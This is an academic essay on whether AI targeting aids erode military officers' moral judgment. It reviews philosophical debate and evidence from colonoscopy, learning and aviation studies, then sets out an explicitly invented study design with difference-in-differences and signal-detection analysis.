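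Vallor (2014) also argues in *Armed Robots and Military Virtue* that military virtue keeps soldiers within the moral community. People can regard soldiers as professionals rather than mercenaries or criminals partly because they expect soldiers to fight with restraint and moral purpose. She thinks this expectation also helps soldiers live with what they have done and helps civilians welcome them home. She therefore suggests that armed robots could harm soldiers and civilians whether or not they reduce casualties.

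This is more convincing as a drawback to weigh than as a reason to reject a better machine. If officers wrongly killed 20 people a year and the software would kill five, leaving the officers in charge to preserve their skill would mean 15 more wrongful deaths a year. Staying in charge may also harm the officers. *A Taste of Armageddon* treats moral injury and moral deskilling as opposite risks to a soldier's character, since autonomous weapons might spare soldiers moral injury but expose them to moral deskilling. Skilled officers also have a practical use, because software with a good average record may fail in a city unlike those where the army tested it, and somebody has to recognise the failure.

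Hovd values soldiers' moral skills mainly because they help the army act well. He sees little wrong in moving ethical knowledge from soldiers into the design of machines and institutions, as long as the institution does not lose it. If officers' judgment declined while the army's strikes became more just, Vallor would see a serious loss, but Hovd mostly would not. They could still agree on whether the officers' judgment had declined.

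### Losing a skill, never learning it, and changing the institution

People can mean three different things when they say that automation is deskilling an army:

| Form | What has changed | What to compare it with | How it might look in the command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | An experienced person's ability | The same person's earlier unaided judgments | Three years ago the officer could weigh the children's deaths against the value of the target, and now she can't |
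| Failure to acquire | What newcomers learn | Newcomers at the same stage who trained without the machine | The new lieutenant has never assessed a file that did not already have a score |
| Institutional loss | The organisation's scale, rules or division of work | How the organisation handled similar moral problems before | Each officer judges single strikes well, but nobody has the job of asking what 400 strikes a day are doing to the city |

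Güneysu expects the first two to occur together, and they could reinforce each other. If people learn the skill from those who already have it, newcomers will learn less once the last experienced officers have retired or forgotten what they knew.

Hovd uses trumpet playing to explain how the institutional form differs. Someone may play badly because he never trained or because he stopped practising, but a good trumpeter may also play worse high in the mountains, where the air is thin. His other example is American college basketball, which banned dunking from 1967 to 1976. A player who relied on the dunk became less effective under the new rules without becoming less able to dunk.

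Institutional loss therefore does not fit the usual definition of moral deskilling, because it can happen without any individual losing practice or ability. It is still a real danger, but testing the officers individually would not detect it, and more practice on single strikes would not fix it.

### Hugh Thompson and the girl with the goats

Hovd mainly objects to the idea that only war can teach soldiers the moral skills they need. He quotes the claim in Vallor's later paper that military virtues "cannot be acquired in the classroom, or even in a simulator". In 2013 she said only that it was highly questionable whether simulations could provide enough realism and moral gravity. Hovd thinks she treats military virtue as a kind of virtue unconnected to the courage or honesty that people learn in ordinary life.

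He finds this implausible because most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone, so their training has to build on the habits they already have. He also thinks it would undermine civilian control of the military, since the US Congress would be no better placed to judge an army than Vallor's inexperienced supervisor is to judge a robot. That consequence would be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. The scarcity of combat experience is the better objection. It also limits how much moral practice automation could take away, since most soldiers get little of it in combat anyway.

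Hovd's central example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. When Thompson realised what was happening, he landed his helicopter between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops. Hovd looks for the sources of Thompson's conduct in his life before the war. Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church.

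Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a quieter case that Hovd also recounts. In 2004, Scharre was with a sniper team on the Afghan border when a girl of about five or six approached with some goats. She was scouting for the Taliban, which, as Scharre notes, made her a lawful target. Shooting her was unthinkable to the team, and nobody raised it as an option when they discussed the failed mission afterwards.

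Both cases suggest that ordinary decency can survive in war and guide soldiers there. The snipers hardly needed earlier experience of child scouts to know that they should not shoot this one. But in both cases the right answer was clear to a decent person who could see what was happening. Thompson's achievement was largely his courage, and we cannot tell from his biography which part of his upbringing, if any, produced it. Soldiers with similar childhoods may have taken part in the massacre.

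The strike on the house may call for knowledge that a good upbringing does not supply. The officer would need to know how far to trust an identification based on a phone and, even if the commander were inside, how much his death would achieve and how likely the army was to find him alone later. Hovd accepts that a decent person may need new practical skills to understand an unfamiliar situation. Vallor could reasonably call some of these moral skills, so the disagreement is partly about labels.

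Vallor's argument also doesn't depend on military virtue being a separate kind of virtue. A kind and honest medical student still has to learn to tell parents that their child has died, and will probably do it better after some practice and correction. Vallor needs only the similar claim that *some* of the judgment involved in using force improves with practice in using force. Hovd's objection defeats the stronger prediction that soldiers who stop choosing targets will be unable to tell right from wrong, but they could still get worse at difficult cases.

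### The move from operators to leaders

Hovd thinks the greater danger lies with institutions and their leaders. Autonomous weapons would let a military kill far more people without a matching increase in personnel, and he argues that a large enough increase in scale can change the moral character of an act. Leaders may lack the concepts to recognise the change, even if they are as decent and intelligent as before.

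Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Drones made air power cheaper and reduced the risk to pilots, so the United States could use it more. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the technology itself did not violate the laws of war and that American forces had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this view leaves out scale. Assessing each strike by itself could miss what it was like for civilians to live under armed drones for years.

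This is a plausible account of a moral failure, but the case for calling it deskilling is incomplete. American leaders may never have been good at noticing such effects, in which case they had no such skill to lose. Or they may have noticed and decided that the campaign was worth it. A government lawyer's public defence of a policy is also poor evidence of what the government could see. To show a loss, Hovd would need examples of the same institution recognising a comparable problem before drones made strikes easier.

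Leaders could also lose skill in the way Vallor describes. *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?* (2024), an article on how AI may affect soldiers and their commanders, includes strategic decisions among those in which algorithms may assist or replace people. A general who stops making such decisions loses practice just as the officer does, but his mistakes can affect a whole campaign.

### Whether soldiers become "differently skilled"

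The theologian Nigel Biggar (2023) rejects Vallor's conclusion in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that drone pilots may have little need for physical courage but can still develop prudence, his term for practical wisdom. They make decisions and learn from experience, and fear, pain and anger are less likely to distort their judgment because they are safe. He concludes that they are "differently skilled, not de-skilled".

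Rebera and Wood reach a similar view. They argue that soldiers who fight from a safe distance are better placed to think through difficult moral questions, and that others should therefore expect more of them. They also describe how, in 2023, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin pleaded with the pilots of the Ukrainian drones hunting him through a trench. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a brief discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. One pilot said he had felt sorry for Anitin, although he was an enemy.

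These are good reasons to doubt that distance destroys moral skill, but both arguments concern people who still make decisions. Biggar expects pilots to become prudent because they accumulate experience of deciding, which is close to Vallor's starting point. By his reasoning, the same pilots would have much less opportunity to develop prudence if they only watched an autonomous system choose its targets. His objection therefore succeeds for remote pilots who choose whether to strike but largely fails for supervisors who don't.

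Güneysu answers Biggar differently, pointing out that a person whose skills have declined is also "differently skilled". That is correct, but it doesn't show that soldiers' skills have in fact declined. Consider some invented scores for two groups of officers:

| Task | Trained before the software | Trained with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses wrongful strikes without any advice (of 20) | 16 | 11 |
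| Spots signs that the software is malfunctioning (of 20) | 5 | 15 |

Biggar could say that the newer officers have different skills, and Güneysu could say that they have lost an important one. If the comparison is fair, both are right, because the newer officers can spot malfunctions but have failed to acquire a moral skill. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often they will have to judge a strike for themselves.

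Automation might even protect moral judgment. Wood and Rebera describe judgment as a limited resource that people use up by making decisions and restore by resting. They imagine a commander who could manage the present threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might let an opaque system intercept missiles to free her attention for other decisions. Shooting down missiles gives a commander little practice in sparing civilians, so she might lose little by delegating it and gain time for cases that do exercise her judgment.

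However, some of the decisions that seem easiest to delegate may be the ones from which newcomers learn. Suppose the software handles 280 straightforward files a year and leaves 20 difficult ones to the officers. Concentrating on those 20 could help an experienced officer keep her skill, but a new lieutenant might struggle with them and fail to acquire that skill because she never had the 280 easier ones to learn on.

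Treating judgment as a resource also gives a reason to be cautious about a bad test result. An officer at the end of a long shift may judge badly because she is exhausted. As Wood and Rebera put it, "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". If she does well the next morning, her bad result was due to fatigue rather than deskilling.

### Whether deskilling is the right idea

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is important but object to how others frame it. They argue that deskilling may not be an adequate or even appropriate concept, that writers confuse the "warrior" with the "soldier", and that the concern rests on a "highly speculative" picture of autonomous weapons.

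The history of the term gives some support to their doubts about the concept. Vallor takes the term from the sociology of work, particularly Harry Braverman's 1974 study of how machines and new management methods changed skilled labour. As Hovd explains, Braverman was concerned above all with power. Employers gained control of production as the knowledge it required passed from craftsmen to managers, engineers and machines. An army could change in a similar way without its soldiers' moral judgment getting worse, for instance if headquarters took over decisions that junior officers could still make well.

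But the hypothesis about moral skill does not depend on Braverman. One can drop the word "deskilling" and still ask whether people get worse at judging strikes when they stop judging them. The comparison with factories is misleading only if someone treats losing control over a task as proof that a person can no longer do it.

Confusing warriors with soldiers can also make a loss seem larger than it is. A warrior ideal centred on facing the enemy in person barely applies to an officer at a screen, and she can fall short of it without judging strikes any worse. A deskilling claim about the strike on the house need only concern the skills her job demands.

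The objection that the claim is speculative is stronger. Vallor assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers will build weapons that make better moral decisions than soldiers, and then asks what would happen to the soldiers. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in other work, such as nursing, and that it would be natural for the same to happen in the military. This evidence makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it can't show that soldiers have lost moral skill, especially if the studies measured performance on technical tasks.

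Decision-support systems already exist, so we can ask whether officers are losing practice without imagining superhuman weapons. Whether they are also losing skill remains, in Vallor's words, an "empirical question" that depends on how people use the technology. The objection is therefore sound against anyone who says that armies are already deskilled, but it doesn't show that Vallor's warning is wrong.

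### What a deskilling claim must show

Anyone who claims that automation has deskilled the officer, or a group like hers, has to establish four things:

1. **A level of skill to compare with.** For a loss, this is the same people's earlier results, and for a failure to acquire, the results of similar people who trained without the machine.
2. **Lost practice.** The software's presence is not enough. Investigators need to know how many decisions the officers used to make themselves, how many they make now, and whether anybody told them when they were wrong.
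3. **Worse unaided judgment.** The officers must do worse with the machine's advice removed, on cases of similar difficulty and with enough time and information to judge them.
4. **A cause other than changed orders or attitudes.** Officers may approve more wrongful strikes because a general has relaxed the rules or because they have come to hate the enemy. In either case they may still know exactly which strikes are wrong.

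The reason officers lost the practice also matters. Vallor acknowledges that an army can discourage moral reasoning without automation, by making officers rely on legalistic templates and decision trees. If officers stopped weighing civilian deaths when they began using such a template, two years before the software was introduced, they might be deskilled, but the software would not have started the deskilling.

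Güneysu's account of Gaza shows why a moral deskilling claim must rule out changed orders as the explanation. He quotes a report that the Israeli army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's target lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen each person. An officer who followed that policy could have approved targets in seconds on her first day, even with her moral judgment intact.

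Suppose a group of officers wrongly approved four of 20 unlawful strikes in an unaided test before the software arrived, and nine of 20 three years later. The rise could reflect deskilling, but testing that requires a comparison with a similar unit that went on assessing every file by hand. If that unit also went from four to nine, lost practice is unlikely to be the cause, and investigators should look for something that affected both units, such as new rules of engagement or anger after an attack. If it still approved only four, and the two units had the same orders and attitudes, the case for deskilling would be much stronger.

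## What studies of unaided performance show about skill loss

The unaided test is the central evidence for skill loss because an officer can't defer to advice she never receives. Good performance with the machine can't replace that test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had used AI help later did worse alone than their assisted scores predicted.

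No published study appears to have measured soldiers' moral judgment before and after long use of a targeting system. The nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors, pilots and volunteers solving fraction problems. Much of the wider literature relies on people's reports of their own skills rather than on tests. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concern AI, and those rely overwhelmingly on self-reports. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but their worry is weak evidence of actual skill loss.

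### Polish colonoscopies before and after the software

Even in medicine, direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study of how well clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

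Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial already under way there switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

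*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects several objections that critics have raised to the study. It included only nineteen doctors, and the mix of patients changed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate. After adjustment for sex and for being over 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Those patients may have been healthier. The study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so it cannot show whether they had begun to hurry.

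A less prominent result in the study adds to the doubt. On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the software arrived. They may have lost skill and recovered only half the loss with the software's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Clinics that went without the software over the same months could have helped to settle this, but the study had none.

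The lack of a significant fall in the secondary outcomes is only weak evidence against real skill loss, although critics find it hard to reconcile with such a loss. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is close to the 21% fall in the detection rate but less certain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth, or about 0.013 per examination. The confidence interval allowed for a fall of 0.03.

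Even if the decline was real, it may not have been a loss of ability. The doctors kept practising without the software in nearly half their examinations, and three months is a short time in which to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. A doctor who is used to seeing suspicious spots marked might search less carefully when no marks will appear. So a decline on an unaided test can't be due to deference to a particular piece of advice, but it could still reflect a lingering habit of waiting for advice.

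### Norwegian doctors after the software was gone

A habit like that should fade once the software is permanently removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't depend on laboratory results.

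| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which looks more like chance than a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so the trial could have missed a modest decline. A lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate seems unlikely, although the comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

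Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days while the Norwegians had given it up. Any harm may therefore be temporary. Each Norwegian doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations after they stopped using the software, so doing badly in the first ten and then recovering would barely change the result. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software enough to lose any skill, since it did not help them even when it was on.

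The trial is less reassuring about inexperienced doctors than the table suggests. They did their last-phase examinations an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and one might expect them to have improved by then with or without the software. But after the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, their performance had barely changed. They may already have been as good as they were going to get, or the software may have slowed their learning. Only a comparison with trainees who never used it could show which. Another limitation is that three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

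Pedersen and colleagues mention one other study, by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection rates without the software did not fall over three years, and doctors who started with high rates improved faster. The study is evidence against inevitable decline, though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons unrelated to software.

### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

Experiments can avoid the problem of changing patients by deciding at random who gets the AI, but they usually last minutes instead of months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. Some participants worked through a set of problems with a chatbot that would give the answer on request, and others worked alone. Then the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

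| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and a weak participant with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI but only six of the 191 in the group with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap between the groups was six points, compared with 17 in the first.

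These results don't show the decay of an old skill, because people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just worked through the practice problems themselves and seen their mistakes corrected, so they may just have been better warmed up. The people who had AI may also have stopped trying. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment. Pay did not depend on right answers, so trying was optional.

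Wu and colleagues did pay for right answers. They gave 124 people puzzles in which six objects had to be put in the correct order. For 20 minutes in the middle, one group could buy hints cheaply, another could buy them at a higher price, and the third had none. After the hints were removed, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had none. All three groups had become faster at placing objects correctly since the start. The group with cheap hints had improved the least, but that difference was too weak to rely on. Payment may have restored people's effort and left only a loss of speed, but the tasks and the kind of help differed too much between the studies to be sure.

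All of those comparisons rest on random assignment. Both teams also looked at how people chose to use the AI, where the differences are more striking but harder to interpret. In the second fractions experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used it. The group given no chatbot solved 77%. Since that group and the non-users both worked unaided, the 12-point gap between them probably reflects what kind of person turns down help. The same self-selection may explain part of the poor result among those who took the answers.

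Wu and colleagues similarly found that people who spent more of their time on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, whereas the number of requests made no clear difference. Their paper also cites Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that AI assistance weakened programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, though some ways of working with the AI preserved learning. Again, the participants themselves chose how to work with it.

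*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that how people use help affects their later unaided performance. In an experiment with 704 people, some participants saw messages between exercises about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer in a later unaided test by about 50%. Because the experiment varied who saw the messages, the improvement is hard to attribute to existing differences between people who ask for answers and people who don't. But the messages may also have made people think harder about the exercises, so the drop in requests may not fully explain the improvement.

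This suggests asking what the software gives an officer in the command post. If it gives her a count of the people in the house and she decides for herself, she is more like the person who asked for a hint, but if it recommends a strike, she is more like the one who asked for the answer.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have worked with automation longer than most professions, and their experience suggests that some parts of a skill last better than others. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, Casner and others (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened the thinking needed to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Pilots' minds also wandered more.

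An officer's equivalent of hand skill is finding the footage, working the controls and sending a refusal to the right desk. She could still do all that smoothly after three years of approving recommendations, and a supervisor watching her might wrongly conclude that her judgment was fine. But judging the strike on the house requires almost entirely the kind of thinking that pilots seem to lose. The mind-wandering complicates this comparison, because a pilot who loses track of his position while daydreaming may still know how to navigate and have only had a lapse of attention, which he could correct on the next flight.

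Studies of other tools show mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. They also cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A calculator does the sum, but the student still has to work out which sum to do. Generative AI can do both, and Margondai and colleagues suggest that it might therefore do more harm than earlier tools, though they treat the question as open. I expect the same distinction to matter for targeting software, but nobody has tested it there.

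### How far the findings carry over to moral judgment

Spotting a polyp requires noticing it, while fractions and puzzles require reasoning. None of these tasks involves weighing a person's life against a military gain. The colonoscopy studies are therefore most relevant to the first part of the officer's job, which is to see the children in the footage when nothing on the screen marks them, and much less relevant to whether she can still decide what their presence means for the strike.

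Feedback also differs. In the fractions and puzzle experiments, participants saw the right answer after a mistake. A doctor gets a laboratory report on a growth she removes but usually hears nothing about one she missed, much like the officer. But clinics can calculate each doctor's detection rate and see when it drops. An army that rarely investigates its strikes can't calculate such a rate, so its officers' judgment could decline for years before anyone noticed.

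Loss of moral judgment is harder to measure than loss of skill at finding polyps, because experts can disagree about the right moral answer, whereas a polyp is either present or absent. Suppose experienced lawyers and commanders agree about 12 of 20 test files and split over the other eight. If an officer changes her mind about several of the eight after three years with the software, she may have lost some of her judgment, or she may have adopted a reasonable view that she used to reject. Researchers can identify a decline with any confidence only from the 12 agreed files, but those are probably the easy ones, and a moderately deskilled officer might still do well on them.

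Civilian life gives an officer some protection against losing moral skill, because she goes on making promises, settling quarrels and deciding whom to put first. Doctors and pilots don't get this kind of everyday practice in their technical skills. If Hovd is right that soldiers' morality grows out of ordinary decency, everyday practice should help to preserve the officer's sense that the children matter, but not the judgments that only her job calls for. Any decline would therefore probably affect the specifically military judgments first. This is a guess based on how practice works in other fields, and no study has tested it.

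The most useful substitute for a military study would be an experiment in which people receive moral advice from an AI for some weeks and then judge new cases alone. No published experiment appears to have done this. The studies of cadets by Salatino and colleagues and in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* measured how advice affected the cadets' decisions and sense of responsibility while they were using it, so they do not show how the cadets would have decided a month after it stopped. Advice might also improve unaided judgment, since someone who reads a hundred well-argued recommendations may learn to notice things she used to overlook. Pedersen and colleagues predicted that the benefit of colonoscopy software would similarly outlast its removal, but they found no clear sign that it did.

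## Designing a study that tells the four apart

Suppose an army is about to give some of its officers a targeting aid like the one in the command post. Researchers recruit 200 officers who will use it every day and 200 who will keep assessing files by hand. They test both groups before the aid arrives and again 24 months later. The study and all its results are invented.

Each test mixes justified strikes with wrongful ones, and the officers judge them under four conditions:

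- *Unaided.* The officer gets the facts in writing, the names of the people in the house and the footage. Nothing recommends a strike, and she alone signs.
- *Wrong advice.* She gets the same file, but the software recommends a strike that she should refuse.
- *Abstract display.* She reads the same facts, with a target number and a head count in place of the names and footage.
- *Shared sign-off.* She gets the full file without a recommendation, and an analyst and a legal adviser will sign as well.

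The researchers rotate the files so that each wrongful strike appears equally often under every condition. Otherwise a few hard files could make one condition look worse than the rest. The table shows how often officers approved wrongful strikes.

| Condition | Both groups, month 0 | Users, month 24 | Non-users, month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10% | 19% | 11% |
| Wrong advice | 22% | 31% | 23% |
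| Abstract display | 16% | 25% | 17% |
| Shared sign-off | 15% | 24% | 16% |

Subtracting the unaided rate from each of the other rates gives the immediate effects. At month 0, wrong advice adds 12 points, the abstract display adds 6 and shared sign-off adds 5. Two years later these effects are unchanged in both groups, so deference, distance and shared responsibility do as much harm as before.

The unaided rate rose by nine points among users and by one point among non-users. The non-users' increase presumably reflects something that affected everybody, such as tiredness or a slightly harder second test, so the researchers subtract it: (19 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 8 points. This calculation, called a *difference-in-differences*, gives the estimated skill loss.

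The users judge worse on their own, but they don't defer more, because wrong advice still adds the same 12 points to their error rate. Someone who tested them only with wrong advice would see their errors rise from 22% to 31% and would probably conclude that they were deferring more.

Wrong advice has to be rare in such a test, because officers who notice a mistake may stop trusting the software, as many of the cadets tested by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did. If the software is right 95% of the time, an officer must review about 200 files to see ten wrong recommendations. At two minutes a file, that takes nearly seven hours, which the researchers could spread over several days of an exercise.

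### Growing deference, and skills that never form

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give definitions that help keep these effects apart. The *immediate effect* is what happens when a person gets the machine's help for the first time. The *habituation effect* compares people who have had help all along with people getting it for the first time. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the machine's help with people who never had it. They apply these comparisons to all decisions, whether the advice is right or wrong, but the same comparisons work for wrong advice alone.

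In a second possible result, the users wrongly approve 11% of strikes unaided at month 24, the same as the non-users, but 38% when given wrong advice.

| Comparison at month 24 | Skill loss | Growing deference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect: non-users with wrong advice, minus non-users unaided | 23 − 11 = 12 | 23 − 11 = 12 |
| Habituation effect: users with wrong advice, minus non-users with wrong advice | 31 − 23 = 8 | 38 − 23 = 15 |
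| Skilling effect: users unaided, minus non-users unaided | 19 − 11 = 8 | 11 − 11 = 0 |
| Growth in deference: habituation effect minus skilling effect | 0 | 15 |

The habituation effect is harmful in both columns, so researchers can't use it alone to tell the two problems apart. In the right-hand column, the users' skill is intact, and they would refuse most of these strikes without the software's input.

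Recruits need a different comparison because they have little skill to lose. Suppose new officers wrongly approve 25% of strikes on arrival. After two years, those who assessed files by hand wrongly approve 12%, while those who trained with the aid wrongly approve 24%. A researcher who followed only the aided group would report a small improvement and miss the 12-point gap between the groups, which is a failure to acquire the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes something similar in civilians, who readily used an AI's help to judge news stories but did not learn its methods for spotting false ones.

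*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, adds a third kind of failure called *mis-skilling*, which means learning a flawed skill that looks like a real one. A recruit might learn from the software to assume that whoever carries the commander's phone is the commander. Her unaided errors would cluster on the files where the software is also wrong, whereas an officer who had learned little would make errors of all kinds. Researchers can check for this by recording what the software would have recommended for each unaided file.

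### How certain the eight points would be

An estimate of eight points means little without its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study with other officers. Suppose each officer judges one wrongful strike unaided in each wave. The uncertainty in each of the four percentages depends on the percentage and on the 200 officers behind it. Treating the two waves as independent, the standard error is

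√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the study could not rule out that the aid had done no harm. If the true loss were eight points, a study of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time.

Asking each officer about ten wrongful strikes improves precision, but less than recruiting ten times as many officers would, because an officer who wrongly approves one strike is more likely than others to approve the next. With a within-officor correlation of 0.2, ten answers per officer reduce the variance to (1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.28 of its value with one answer, and the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. The interval then runs from about 3 to 13 points, and the chance of detecting a true eight-point loss rises to about 90%. Beyond ten strikes, it is better to recruit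 more officers, because even an unlimited number of strikes would leave a standard error of 2.1 points with the same 400 officers.

Treating the waves as independent is cautious, because an officer who is careless at month 0 will probably be careless at month 24 too. Comparing each officer with herself removes some of the noise from differences between officers.

The finding that deference did not grow is less certain than the finding of skill loss, because it depends on comparing eight percentages instead of four. On the same assumptions, its standard error is about four points even with ten files per condition. Deference could therefore have risen or fallen by nearly eight points even though the estimate stayed at 12.

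### Worse judgment or greater willingness to strike

Officers may approve more wrongful strikes because they have become worse at telling them from justified ones, or because they have become more willing to approve both kinds. To separate the two explanations, the researchers also need the officers' answers on justified strikes.

Signal detection theory provides the method. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, it assumes that each case presents a person with some amount of evidence, and that she answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold she has set. Here a "hit" is a justified strike approved and a "false alarm" is a wrongful strike approved. The function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Two numbers then describe the officer:

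- *d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms), her ability to tell the two kinds of strike apart
- *c* = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)], her threshold, where a lower number means greater willingness to strike

| Justified strikes approved | Wrongful strikes approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| 94% | 16% | 2.55 | −0.28 |
| 81% | 19% | 1.76 | 0 |

The officers in the second row approve more wrongful strikes than those in the first only because they have lowered their threshold for approval. Both groups are equally good at telling wrongful strikes from justified ones, while the officers in the third row are worse at it.

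At month 24, the users in the main study approved 19% of the unjustified strikes when working unaided. If they also approved 81% of the justified ones, they match the third row and have lost skill. But if they approved 95% of the justified ones, their d′ is still about 2.5, and the extra wrongful approvals come from greater willingness to strike. The eight extra points count as skill loss only if d′ has also fallen.

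The same check is useful for moral distance. An officer who cares less about the people in the house should demand less evidence before approving a strike, which would lower her threshold but leave her d′ unchanged. Social distance seems to work this way in simulated shooting tasks. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, participants set a lower threshold for deciding that a target was holding a gun when the target was Black than when the target was white. If the abstract display reduced d′ instead, the researchers should suspect that it had hidden information the officers needed.

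Pooling all the officers' answers can suggest a serious loss of skill when there has been none. Suppose the aid makes half the officers very permissive and the other half very strict, without making any of them worse at telling justified strikes from wrongful ones. The permissive half approve 99% of justified strikes and 39% of wrongful ones, while the strict half approve 61% and 1%. Each officer still has a d′ of about 2.6, but the group as a whole approves 80% of justified strikes and 20% of wrongful ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7.

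To avoid this, the researchers have to estimate each officer's threshold separately, and ten wrongful strikes per officer are barely enough. About a third of officers with a true error rate of 10% would approve none of the ten, and the formula can't produce a threshold from an error rate of zero. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, which used a shooting task with civilians, dealt with this by setting a minimum false-alarm rate of 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of unarmed targets. With ten files that minimum is 9%, so an officer who made no mistakes would score almost the same as one who made one. A statistical model that estimates all the officers' thresholds together would handle this better, because it uses data from the whole group to improve the estimate for an officer with few answers.

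### Who gets the aid, who leaves and which rules change

A difference-in-differences assumes that, without the aid, the users would have changed as much as the non-users did. This may not hold because armies tend to give new tools to particular units first, often the busiest. If heavier work alone would have raised the users' unaided errors by five points instead of one, the aid caused a loss of four points instead of eight. Equal scores at month 0 don't rule this out, because two groups can have the same score while their scores are changing at different rates. Also testing both groups a year before the aid arrives would show whether their scores had been changing at the same rate.

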